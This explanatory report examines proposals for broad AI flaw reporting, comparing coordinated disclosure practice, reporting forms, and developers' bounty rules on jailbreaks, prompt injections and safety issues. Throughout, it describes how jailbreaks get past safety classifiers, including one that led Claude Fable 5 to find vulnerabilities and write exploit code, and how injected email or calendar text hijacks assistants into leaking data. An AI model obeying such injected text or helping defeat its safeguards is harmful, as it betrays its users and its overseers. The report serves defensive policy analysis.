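# Objections to Broad Flaw Reporting for AI Models

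## What broad flaw reporting is and who has proposed it

Broad flaw reporting means that an AI developer accepts reports from outsiders about any unwanted behavior of its system, including biased answers, dangerous advice and outputs that break the developer's own rules. AI developers that invite outside reports have often asked only for security vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could use to steal data or disable a service. Since 2024 a group of academics, security specialists and AI practitioners has argued that developers should invite reports of other flaws too. Developers and security practitioners have raised objections, mostly in program rules, blog posts and consultation notes and seldom at length.

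The proposal borrows most of its practices from software security, where researchers and vendors have worked out over about thirty years how outsiders should report a product's vulnerabilities to the company that makes it.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher notices that changing one digit in a web address brings up another customer's invoices. Posting this online would warn customers, but it would also tell thieves where to look before the company could fix the flaw. The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately and nobody publishes the flaw until the company has repaired the product.

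CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between researchers and vendors, divides vulnerability disclosure into six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The first two are discovery and reporting, when the finder writes up the problem and sends it to the vendor or, if necessary, to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor then validates the report and ranks it against the others in the queue, which is called triage. The fourth phase is remediation, ideally with a software patch. The fifth is public awareness, when the vendor, the reporter or the coordinator publishes an advisory. The last is deployment, because whoever runs the product must install the patch before it can protect anyone.

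In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners advise vendors to answer reporters within a few business days, let them check the fix, and offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. They also recommend the widest possible scope for the systems and methods that researchers may try. This is not support for broad flaw reporting, because the agencies still treat a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that somebody can exploit.

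The embargo is the period between the private report and publication, and its length is a compromise. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same weakness on their own, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. Embargoes are now getting shorter because AI tools find vulnerabilities quickly. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the embargo on problems the AI developer finds in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for severe problems and 45 for the rest.

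In a bug bounty, the vendor pays for valid reports that fall within a published scope, which lists the products and kinds of problem covered. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 40% offered rewards, 16% ran a program without payment, and 36% had no public channel. Earlier research they cite found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend finding the same problems itself. CISA and the NSA suggest that vendors consider a bounty and note that outside firms can run it, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

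### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

The standard definition of a security vulnerability comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which catalogs publicly known vulnerabilities under CVE numbers. Under this definition, a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The invoice page fits this definition, but many problems with AI models do not. For example, if a medical-imaging model reads scans less accurately for patients of one race, there is no intruder or stolen data, and a security engineer would have nothing to patch.

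Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" for such cases and defined it as unexpected model behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, define it more widely, as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Under this definition, a flaw needs no attacker and need not have hurt anyone yet. The 2024 definition lets a developer narrow what counts as a flaw by what it writes in its documentation. Because the later definition includes implicit policies, a reporter can appeal to an unwritten standard, which catches more problems and also gives reporters and developers more to argue about.

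An incident is an event in which harm has happened. A chatbot's tendency to give bad mental health advice, for example, is a flaw, and it leads to an incident when a user follows the advice and comes to harm. Safety engineers also use the term "hazard" for a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

Two kinds of attack on language models come up constantly in this debate, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user might get a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon by asking it to play a character who has no rules. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material the model will read, and the text makes the model act against its own user. An assistant with access to someone's inbox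 might open an email that tells it to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. Cattell and colleagues point out that the danger of prompt injection depends on the setting. An injected instruction may do little harm in a bare chatbot but a great deal in one with access to email or a calendar, so the same weakness may be a security vulnerability in only some products.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

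The 2024 proposal by Cattell and colleagues starts from the fact that everyone expects machine learning models to make mistakes. A report that a spam filter let one email through is almost useless to the vendor, and thousands of such emails might only call for fresh training data. A simple method for getting past the filter is more serious. To separate reportable flaws from ordinary errors, they use the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model.

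Under the proposal, the vendor would extend the card to cover the model's intent (what it is for and how well it should perform) and its scope (its limits and the known problems that the vendor does not plan to fix soon). One sample statement of intent is that an image generator depicts people in particular careers at the demographic rates of the United States. A reporter could test that by requesting several hundred pictures of nurses and counting how many show each demographic group. The reporter then submits the inputs and outputs and argues that they violate the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behavior violates the card. It may also object that the samples are unrepresentative.

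The Coordinated Flaw Disclosure proposal describes going public as the only recourse for a finder whose report a software vendor rejects. It would add an appeal to an independent panel, whose members could look at the vendor's confidential data before ruling. The vendor would avoid a public dispute but would not have the final say. Automatic checks would rerun the submitted samples on the current model and on later versions, because old problems come back. If enough people began using a general-purpose model for something its model card never mentioned, a "common use" clause would bring that use into scope.

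The scheme depends heavily on the model card, because reporters have little to hold a developer to if its card promises little. Cattell and colleagues describe the French developer Mistral's card for its base model as too sparse for such a process, and they concede that the field has no standard for what a card must contain. They also concede that a report of bias may itself rest on a biased sample, and that an outsider may be unable to tell. They planned a trial for the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with model cards, a submission platform and a panel of adjudicators.

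### Standard reports and a coordination center

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 co-authors published a larger plan, which Longpre and Appel summarize in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Reporters would fill in a standard form with the system's identity, the time, a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policy that the behavior violates, and tags to help with ranking. For flaws in the model's outputs, the plan recommends including a statistic on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Reporters would then do part of the checking, since one alarming screenshot would no longer make a complete report.

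Developers would replace the email address with a reporting interface, allow anonymous submissions and offer safe harbor. Longpre and Appel argue that terms of service against "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, when read broadly, deter people who would otherwise look for problems. Developers whose bounties are limited to security are asked only to "consider" including safety and trustworthiness.

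The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a clearinghouse that would receive reports and pass them to everyone able to act: data providers, model developers, hosting services, app makers who build on the model, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Longpre says that people who find flaws now either email the developer and never hear back, or shame it on social media.

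### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, released on July 1, 2026, is a working demonstration of broad flaw reporting. It is an open-source web form for reporting flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents in any general-purpose AI system. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which the form does not accept. The first two answers determine the report's type (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and which further questions the reporter sees. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

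After completing a report, the reporter can download it in a machine-readable format and choose recipients from a list that the software pre-selects according to the systems involved. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default. Longpre and colleagues describe automatically sending reports to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in the launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, that the demo delivers to only a few organizations that have agreed to take its reports. Delivery to most of the intended recipients was still planned in July 2026.

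Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, which they chose because people in the field discuss them most. The systems range from developers' own channels to public databases of AI failures such as AVID, AIID and AIAAIC. They consulted these systems' forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some details may have changed since.

| Reporting system | Accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing |
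|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google (AI bounty) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
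| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, previously reported incidents | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AIID | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards, all incidents | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |

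Databases, an international organization and Mozilla's bounty platform accept the widest range of reports, but none of them could retrain Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT. The comparison of forms probably understates slightly the range that developers accept, since Piao and colleagues quote an Anthropic policy that invites reports on model safety. The column on sharing overstates how much developers share. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports, including three run by or for AI developers, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors.

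They also found that most forms fail to collect what developers need. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. If a report names only "Claude", the recipient has to guess which version and mode the reporter used and how they reached it.

The same team consulted 49 people from 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The rest came from incident databases, safety groups, coordination bodies, bounty platforms and policy organizations. The participants saw early prototypes and answered questions about them, and the security researchers among them filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier. Reporters wanted a short form and recipients wanted a long one, so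 as a compromise the form has six compulsory fields and the rest are optional.

The standing questions for these 49 people covered which fields to include, how to word and order them, and how recipients would like to receive reports. None covered whether a developer should accept every kind of flaw, so these people should not be counted as supporters of broad flaw reporting. Longpre and colleagues have not measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or quicker triage, and they leave that to future work.

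### The case for breadth

The proposers' main complaint is that flaws go unreported. They say researchers do not know where to report them, fear legal trouble, or tell only one company. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. The proposers' account is believable and comes from people who do the work, but it is testimony, and nobody has counted the flaws that researchers found and kept to themselves.

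The other argument is that some flaws transfer, meaning they appear in models from several developers. Appel told Stanford HAI that this happens because the models share similar training data or architectures. Zhu and colleagues think a conscientious researcher might want to notify a dozen organizations, and that the forms could take a day or more. Their evidence is strongest for jailbreaks. A 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues described attacks that carried over from one language model to another. It is less clear how often racial bias or a tendency to flatter carries over. Either way, transfer is a reason to send a report to more companies, but it does not show that a company's program should cover bias as well as security breaches.

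Better support for that comes from outside the group. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 recorded AI incidents and found that most of the incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. A program limited to security will miss much of what the public complains about. Longpre and colleagues add that broad intake reduces the number of real problems lost because the reporter picked the wrong category.

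### Who stands to gain, and who objects

Developers would pay for most of this. Their staff would have to read the reports, try to reproduce the behavior and answer the people who sent them, and a flaw bounty would add the cost of rewards. Companies that run bounty programs stand to earn money instead. Longpre and Appel recommend HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Humane Intelligence as providers of suitable reporting interfaces, and all three are among the 24 organizations whose staff helped write the 2025 paper. Cohen and Sherrets name themselves as co-authors of that paper in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, and Cohen is HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer. This interest is a reason to check their claims about cost with some care, but it does not show that the claims are wrong. Google and Microsoft are also among the 24 organizations, so opinion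 does not divide neatly between developers and everyone else. Avijit Ghosh worked on the 2024 and 2026 proposals, and Longpre led those of 2025 and 2026, so agreement among the proposals is weaker evidence than it looks.

The first objection is usually that open programs would be overwhelmed by worthless reports. Hale (2026) covers a case from ordinary software in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, and security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues worried about floods of near-identical reports on models. A related objection is that checking even an honest report about model behavior takes too much work. Cattell and colleagues give critics some support on this point by admitting how hard such reports are to judge.

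Critics also argue that working reproductions of flaws are too dangerous to share. Longpre and colleagues themselves list the risk that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, allows the organization to withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors.

Another objection is that jailbreaks already circulating publicly need no coordination. Transluce takes a position close to this on most behavioral flaws. It decides case by case whether to warn the developer first and considers whether secrecy would help the public at all, but it generally gives advance notice of new universal jailbreaks. Finally, some security practitioners fear that vulnerability handling would lose its meaning if the same channel took in every complaint about a model's behavior. Bounty platform staff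 told Longpre and colleagues that some platforms handle only traditional security issues and that assessing other flaws requires different expertise.

Developers have recorded their own reluctance most fully in their bounty rules, where they list what they will not accept and sometimes explain why.

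## Why AI developers keep most model behavior out of their bounty programs

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, it offered between $200 and $20,000 for security bugs but ruled the content of ChatGPT's prompts and responses "strictly out of scope". The company explained that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not individual bugs that an engineer can fix directly, according to *Openai bug bounty chatgpt no jailbreak*, a copy of The Verge's report from that month. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have since set similar limits, and OpenAI has changed its own.

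### What four developers pay for

OpenAI (2026) added a second program on March 25, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that could do real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities. Most of it concerns agents, products such as ChatGPT Agent that browse websites and take other actions for a user. Researchers can earn a reward by showing that an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak information or do damage, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for ways to evade account bans and for outputs that reveal its proprietary information. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, as do other outputs that break the content policy without demonstrable harm. OpenAI's examples are rude language and facts that anyone could find with a search engine.

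OpenAI may accept any other flaw, case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This in effect turns the company's 2023 objection into an entry requirement, and much of the burden of meeting it falls on the reporter. The top reward of $7,500 is for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommended fixes, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

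Google began accepting AI reports through its general abuse program in 2023 and launched a separate program for them in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the new program pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini, and up to $15,000 for one that extracts sensitive data. Exceptional reports can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The program does not pay for jailbreaks, prompt injections or alignment issues (roughly, cases where a model's behavior departs from what its developer intended).

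The exclusion of prompt injections does not cover every such attack. A user who types a hostile instruction into their own chat gets no reward. But if somebody sends a calendar invitation with hidden text that makes the recipient's assistant act against the recipient, the attack is in a paid category, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google made the same distinction in its 2023 criteria, which excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session. The criteria also excluded any harm that was already possible with other tools, such as answering a dangerous question when the answer is already online.

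Anthropic limits its public bounty to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but Anthropic asks people to email such problems to a separate address with enough detail to replicate them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program where researchers can submit for review jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its model Claude Fable 5. The announcement does not mention payment.

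Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in its Copilot assistant that demonstrably affect customers' security. The rules of its *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, normally exclude content problems, leaks of the hidden instructions that steer the assistant, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft has similar exclusions for the version of Copilot in its office software.

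Google, OpenAI and Microsoft pay most readily for reports of flaws that let one person use a model against another. An ordinary jailbreak doesn't fit this pattern because there is usually no victim in the conversation. A model that reads scans less accurately for patients of one race doesn't fit either, because nobody is attacking those patients, though this flaw may do more damage than many of the bugs that earn bounties.

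Few AI vendors say as much as these companies do. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner, and only 48 of them (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The study classed 17% of all vendors as "proactive", mostly companies that provide models and explain which AI reports they want. Another 44% accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 39% either rejected AI reports or had no reporting channel.

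Where policies did address AI, model extraction, meaning theft of a model or a close copy of it, was in scope 90% of the time. Prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, harmful output 45%, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%. The study predates OpenAI's safety program, so these figures may understate what developers now accept from people who test agents. Still, excluding jailbreaks is the usual policy, although a substantial minority of vendors have managed to include them.

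### The argument that behavior has no discrete fix

The developers' reasons are scattered over several pages of rules and announcements. Put together, they make an argument with four steps:

1. A bounty is for discrete defects, which engineers can locate, repair and test.
2. Unwanted outputs come in unlimited variants, because users can phrase a request in endless ways.
3. A report of one bad output therefore does not lead to a fix.
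4. Rewards and disclosure deadlines, which assume that a fix is coming, therefore do not suit reports about model behavior.

OpenAI most clearly makes the claims about discrete defects and fixes. Its current program page, as quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum essay, describes disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Anthropic comes close to the claim about unlimited variants in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which calls full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" for any AI model. Google supports the conclusion about rewards. SecurityWeek reported that the company told researchers a vulnerability reward program is not the right format for content problems. The point about disclosure deadlines is inferred from the other claims.

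Google and OpenAI pay bounties for prompt injection when there is a victim, which suggests that bounties can handle more than discrete defects. An attacker can word a planted instruction in as many ways as a jailbreaker can word a request, and training a model to ignore one wording leaves the others. With its 50% threshold, OpenAI also acknowledges that the defect may appear on one attempt and not on the next.

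Developers have a reasonable case for treating prompt injections differently from jailbreaks. If an injected email makes an assistant forward private messages, engineers can fix the product without changing the model, for example by making the assistant ask before it sends anything. The reporter has then found a missing safeguard, which is much closer to an ordinary software bug. With a jailbreak, the harm comes from the text the model writes, so asking for confirmation would not help. But engineers can still filter that text before it reaches the user, so the difference is one of degree.

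Ordinary software can also have unlimited variants of the same flaw. Anthropic and Microsoft deal with them by counting causes instead of individual examples. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and when two people report the same problem, it pays only the first. In its May 2026 rules, it warned researchers that it was reworking how Claude Code, its programming tool, asks for permission before running commands, and that it would probably close new reports of ways around the permission prompt as duplicates. Microsoft likewise withholds rewards for whole categories of vulnerability while it looks for a broad remedy.

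Paying per cause is harder with a language model. A role-play prompt and a request written in cipher may get past the safeguards for the same reason or for different ones, and there is no faulty line of code to show which. A developer would have to investigate each jailbreak before it knew whether it owed anyone money. This difficulty is a better objection to paying for jailbreaks than the number of possible prompts.

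The objection about endless variants applies to jailbreaks, but most of the flaws in the wider proposal are not jailbreaks. If an image generator draws nearly every nurse as a woman, it has one flaw, however many prompts bring it out. The developer might need to retrain the model to correct it, which could take months. That delay is a separate problem from endless variants, and developers say little about it in their published reasons.

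### A report that led to a fix

In June 2026 Anthropic did fix a single reported jailbreak, under considerable pressure. It had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past these safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 placed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

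According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was minor. Several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, less than three weeks after imposing them.

This case refutes the claim that reports about model behavior never lead to fixes, since one report led to a fairly quick fix. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and a developer that did this for every jailbreak would gradually make its model useless to programmers. Few reports would get this response anyway, because few take a company's best model off the market. Anthropic also says that engineers can find and patch software vulnerabilities more easily than jailbreaks.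 Developers can therefore still object that each fix is partial and makes the model less useful to legitimate users.

If fixes are expensive, a developer needs to know which reports deserve one. Anthropic has been drafting a severity scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The version that Anthropic published covers jailbreaks for hacking and runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors score four things:

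- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the assessors give it an overall score of zero and stop there. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Google used the same reasoning in 2023 to decide what to pay for, excluding harm that was already possible with other tools, whereas Anthropic uses it to assess reports it has already received.

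Anthropic's draft also lets assessors raise the rating of a jailbreak because it has no near-term remedy. OpenAI's bounty rules treat the lack of a discrete fix as a reason to exclude a report. Both approaches can be sensible, since OpenAI is deciding which reports to pay for and Anthropic is deciding which jailbreaks to monitor. But a developer that accepts Anthropic's reasoning cannot also hold that a report is worthless because nobody can act on it soon.

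### Whether safeguards improve anyway

Developers could accept all this and still say that individual reports are a poor way to make models safer. Their best evidence is that safeguards have improved while public bounties excluded jailbreaks.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. The time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which covered the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried, though the safeguards varied widely in quality.

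In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute said the team took over seven hours to jailbreak one model, whereas a public attack the testers already knew about had worked on an earlier one. Davies credited the progress to effort and investment, and had seen no evidence that models become harder to jailbreak simply by getting smarter.

This partly supports the developers' position, because if the gains came from investment in safeguards as a whole, a company may do better to spend its money there than on thousands of separate reports. Anthropic partly takes this approach with its classifiers, setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that someone who gets slightly past a classifier usually reaches only harmless material. This "safety margin" protects against jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

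The same figures can also support the case for broad flaw reporting. The earlier model was easy to break because an attack that was already public still worked on it, which looks more like a failure to act on known problems than proof that acting on them is pointless. The institute's testers are also outsiders who find flaws and tell developers. Computer Weekly reported that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, described the institute's work as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before wide use. The timings show that safeguards can improve, but not how much of the improvement came from general investment and how much from the reports that guided it.

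More recently, internal testers and an external bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic later put the total at thousands of hours, counting work by the US government, the UK institute and private organizations, and still knew of no universal jailbreak. These totals are not directly comparable with the institute's figures, because the institute timed how long its team took to succeed, whereas Anthropic added up the hours of many people who failed. Still, both sets of results show universal jailbreaks becoming harder to find, and the change is large.

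Unlike universal jailbreaks, narrow ones have not become rare. The government heard about Amazon's within three days of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic expects people to find many more minor ones. General investment seems to have been most effective against universal jailbreaks, which are also the kind developers will pay outsiders to find.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered large rewards for universal jailbreaks, mainly ones that get a model to help with biological or chemical weapons. They run these bounties separately from their public programs and choose who may take part.

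| Date | Developer | What participants test | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Safeguards not yet released to the public | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Classifiers against weapons questions | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 in its Codex desktop app | $25,000 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Classifiers against biological questions | $35,000 |

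Anthropic gave participants in the 2024 program access to a safeguard system it had not yet deployed. When the first bounty of May 2025 closed, Anthropic moved its participants to a new one for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who find universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and other public sites. The details of the two 2026 bounties come from the Effective Altruism Forum essay.

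OpenAI's contests show how a developer can define a vague problem precisely enough to offer a bounty for it. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first participant to find one prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000. In the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), participants also had to avoid triggering the moderation system. OpenAI had written the questions in advance, so nobody needed to argue afterward about whether an output was harmful enough or broke an unwritten policy.

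These bounties suggest that rewards can suit some model behavior. A universal jailbreak is a behavioral flaw that may take months to fix, and another one probably exists. Developers still pay because the finding is rare and could help someone make a weapon, and because they can tell whether an attempt succeeded. A company could run a similar contest for racial bias in medical advice, with the patients' details and the passing score fixed in advance.

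That would still be far from broad flaw reporting. The contests work well because OpenAI chose the model, questions, dates and participants. Applicants had to give their affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. A broad program would lose most of these advantages because it would accept reports from people the company didn't know, about problems it hadn't thought to ask about. The contests are good evidence that developers can reward reports about behavior, but only weak evidence that they could afford to reward all of them.

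The contests also avoid disclosure deadlines. Participants in OpenAI's contests sign a nondisclosure agreement that covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, and OpenAI's announcements give no date when participants may publish. Anthropic's current bounty also requires such an agreement, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the embargo ends, which gives the vendor a reason to fix the flaw quickly. Under these agreements, the developer decides whether the public ever learns of a finding. Whether or not this much secrecy is necessary, outsiders cannot easily judge what the contests have achieved, because even a winner would need permission to describe how they won.

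### What the programs have found

The public programs have published more, though mostly about security. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's first bounty had turned up 14 vulnerabilities by the day after its announcement, with an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, and a single $6,500 payment accounts for much of the average. By March 2026 the program had rewarded 409 issues, according to the news summary site particlenews.pages.dev.

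In 2024, Google's abuse program, which then included AI products, paid more than $290,000 for over 250 valid reports, or about $1,160 each (Google, 2025). Payouts had grown by 40% in a year. SecurityWeek reported that Google had paid researchers more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products by October 2025, when it gave AI its own program.

Much of that money may have come from one event. In April 2025 Google invited researchers to Tokyo to attack its AI products, and they filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. If the $430,000 includes the Tokyo rewards, Google paid very little for AI flaws in the rest of the two years. The Tokyo rewards averaged around $5,700 per report, about five times the average in the abuse program. Google's experience is encouraging for programs that pay invited experts to find security flaws in AI products,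 but it is little evidence of what members of the public would find if Google paid for any bad output.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closest to testing a somewhat wider scope, and its early results look meager. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, it had rewarded six reports, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. In the essay's view, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. It also suggests that too few people may know about the program, or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

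The essay dates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty to July 2025, but OpenAI opened its first biology contest that month and didn't announce the Safety Bug Bounty until March 2026. Unless OpenAI ran the program privately beforehand, the six rewards came in over a period about eight months shorter than the essay implies. That makes the number less damning, although the security bounty had more than twice as many findings within a day or so.

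The author also claims that OpenAI requires every safety flaw to appear in at least half of all attempts, and objects that terrorists who want help with a weapon need to succeed only once. According to OpenAI's announcement, the 50% threshold applies to attacks that hijack another user's agent, and the program excludes jailbreaks for weapons information. The essay itself quotes a softer rule from the program page, which lets OpenAI accept less reliable exploits if their impact is high and the researcher can show that they are not flukes. The objection still has some force for agents, because a planted instruction that works one time in ten could do a lot of damage if thousands of people's agents read it.

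The program's six small rewards do not show that a wider scope fails, because the program excludes the flaws that are easiest to find, asks reporters to suggest remedies, and pays at most $7,500. Microsoft offers up to $30,000 for a flaw in Copilot, and researchers who can hijack an agent can earn more elsewhere. Still, the offer of money has not yet brought in reports of a large number of serious agent flaws.

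### Refusing payment and refusing reports

All of these arguments are about which reports a developer should pay for, and they apply much less to which reports it should read. The four companies seem to agree, because each accepts at least some reports about model behavior without paying for them.

Google asks people to use the reporting functions inside its products and to include the model, the context and other technical details, according to SecurityWeek. A button inside the product could supply some of those details automatically, so the recipient wouldn't have to guess the model version. Microsoft accepts reports of content problems through the same portal as vulnerabilities, under the heading "AI derived harm". Anthropic takes reports by email, and OpenAI has a form for reporting content.

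The claim that one report yields no fix is a reason to collect more reports. If a developer can learn almost nothing from a single bad answer, it needs many to see a pattern, work out how common it is and decide whether to retrain. Cattell and colleagues made the same point about spam filters. A company that believes it has to handle model behavior in bulk should want broad reporting, as long as it can sort the reports.

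The proposal for broad flaw reporting leaves wider bounties optional, so a developer could accept nearly all of it without paying for any jailbreak reports. The developer would probably receive fewer reports but would save money.

The proposers want people who report behavioral flaws to get the treatment that security researchers already expect, which present arrangements don't provide. Anthropic promises people who report vulnerabilities an acknowledgment within three business days, an effort to keep them informed, and safe harbor if they follow the rules. Its paragraph about jailbreaks and other safety issues contains only an email address and a request for enough detail to replicate the problem.

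## Whether open reporting brings a flood of worthless reports

If a developer treated everyone who reports a behavioral flaw as it treats security researchers, its staff would have to read and answer every report. Critics expect most of those reports to be worthless. They argue that an easy form brings in more reports and a reward brings in more still. AI tools can write a convincing report in seconds, whether or not the problem exists. Behavioral flaws are also easy to report, because anyone who can chat with a model can provoke a bad answer and submit it. Critics therefore expect the share of valid reports to fall until the program is no longer worth the work of running it.

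Software maintainers base the claims about rewards and AI tools on experience. The claim about chatting with a model extends that experience to a different kind of report, and there is much less evidence for it. The reports in the best-documented case of a flooded program, curl, concern bugs in ordinary software, not the behavior of AI models.

### How curl's bounty ended

curl is a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that it has about 30 billion installations. In April 2019 the project began offering rewards for vulnerabilities through the bounty platform HackerOne. A minor flaw earned $500 and a critical one up to $10,000, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference. By the time the bounty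 closed, researchers had earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Most reports were wrong even in the good years. By the start of 2024 the project had received 415, of which 64 (15%) described real vulnerabilities and another 77 mostly described ordinary bugs. Stenberg didn't much mind the bad ones, because they were usually easy to spot.

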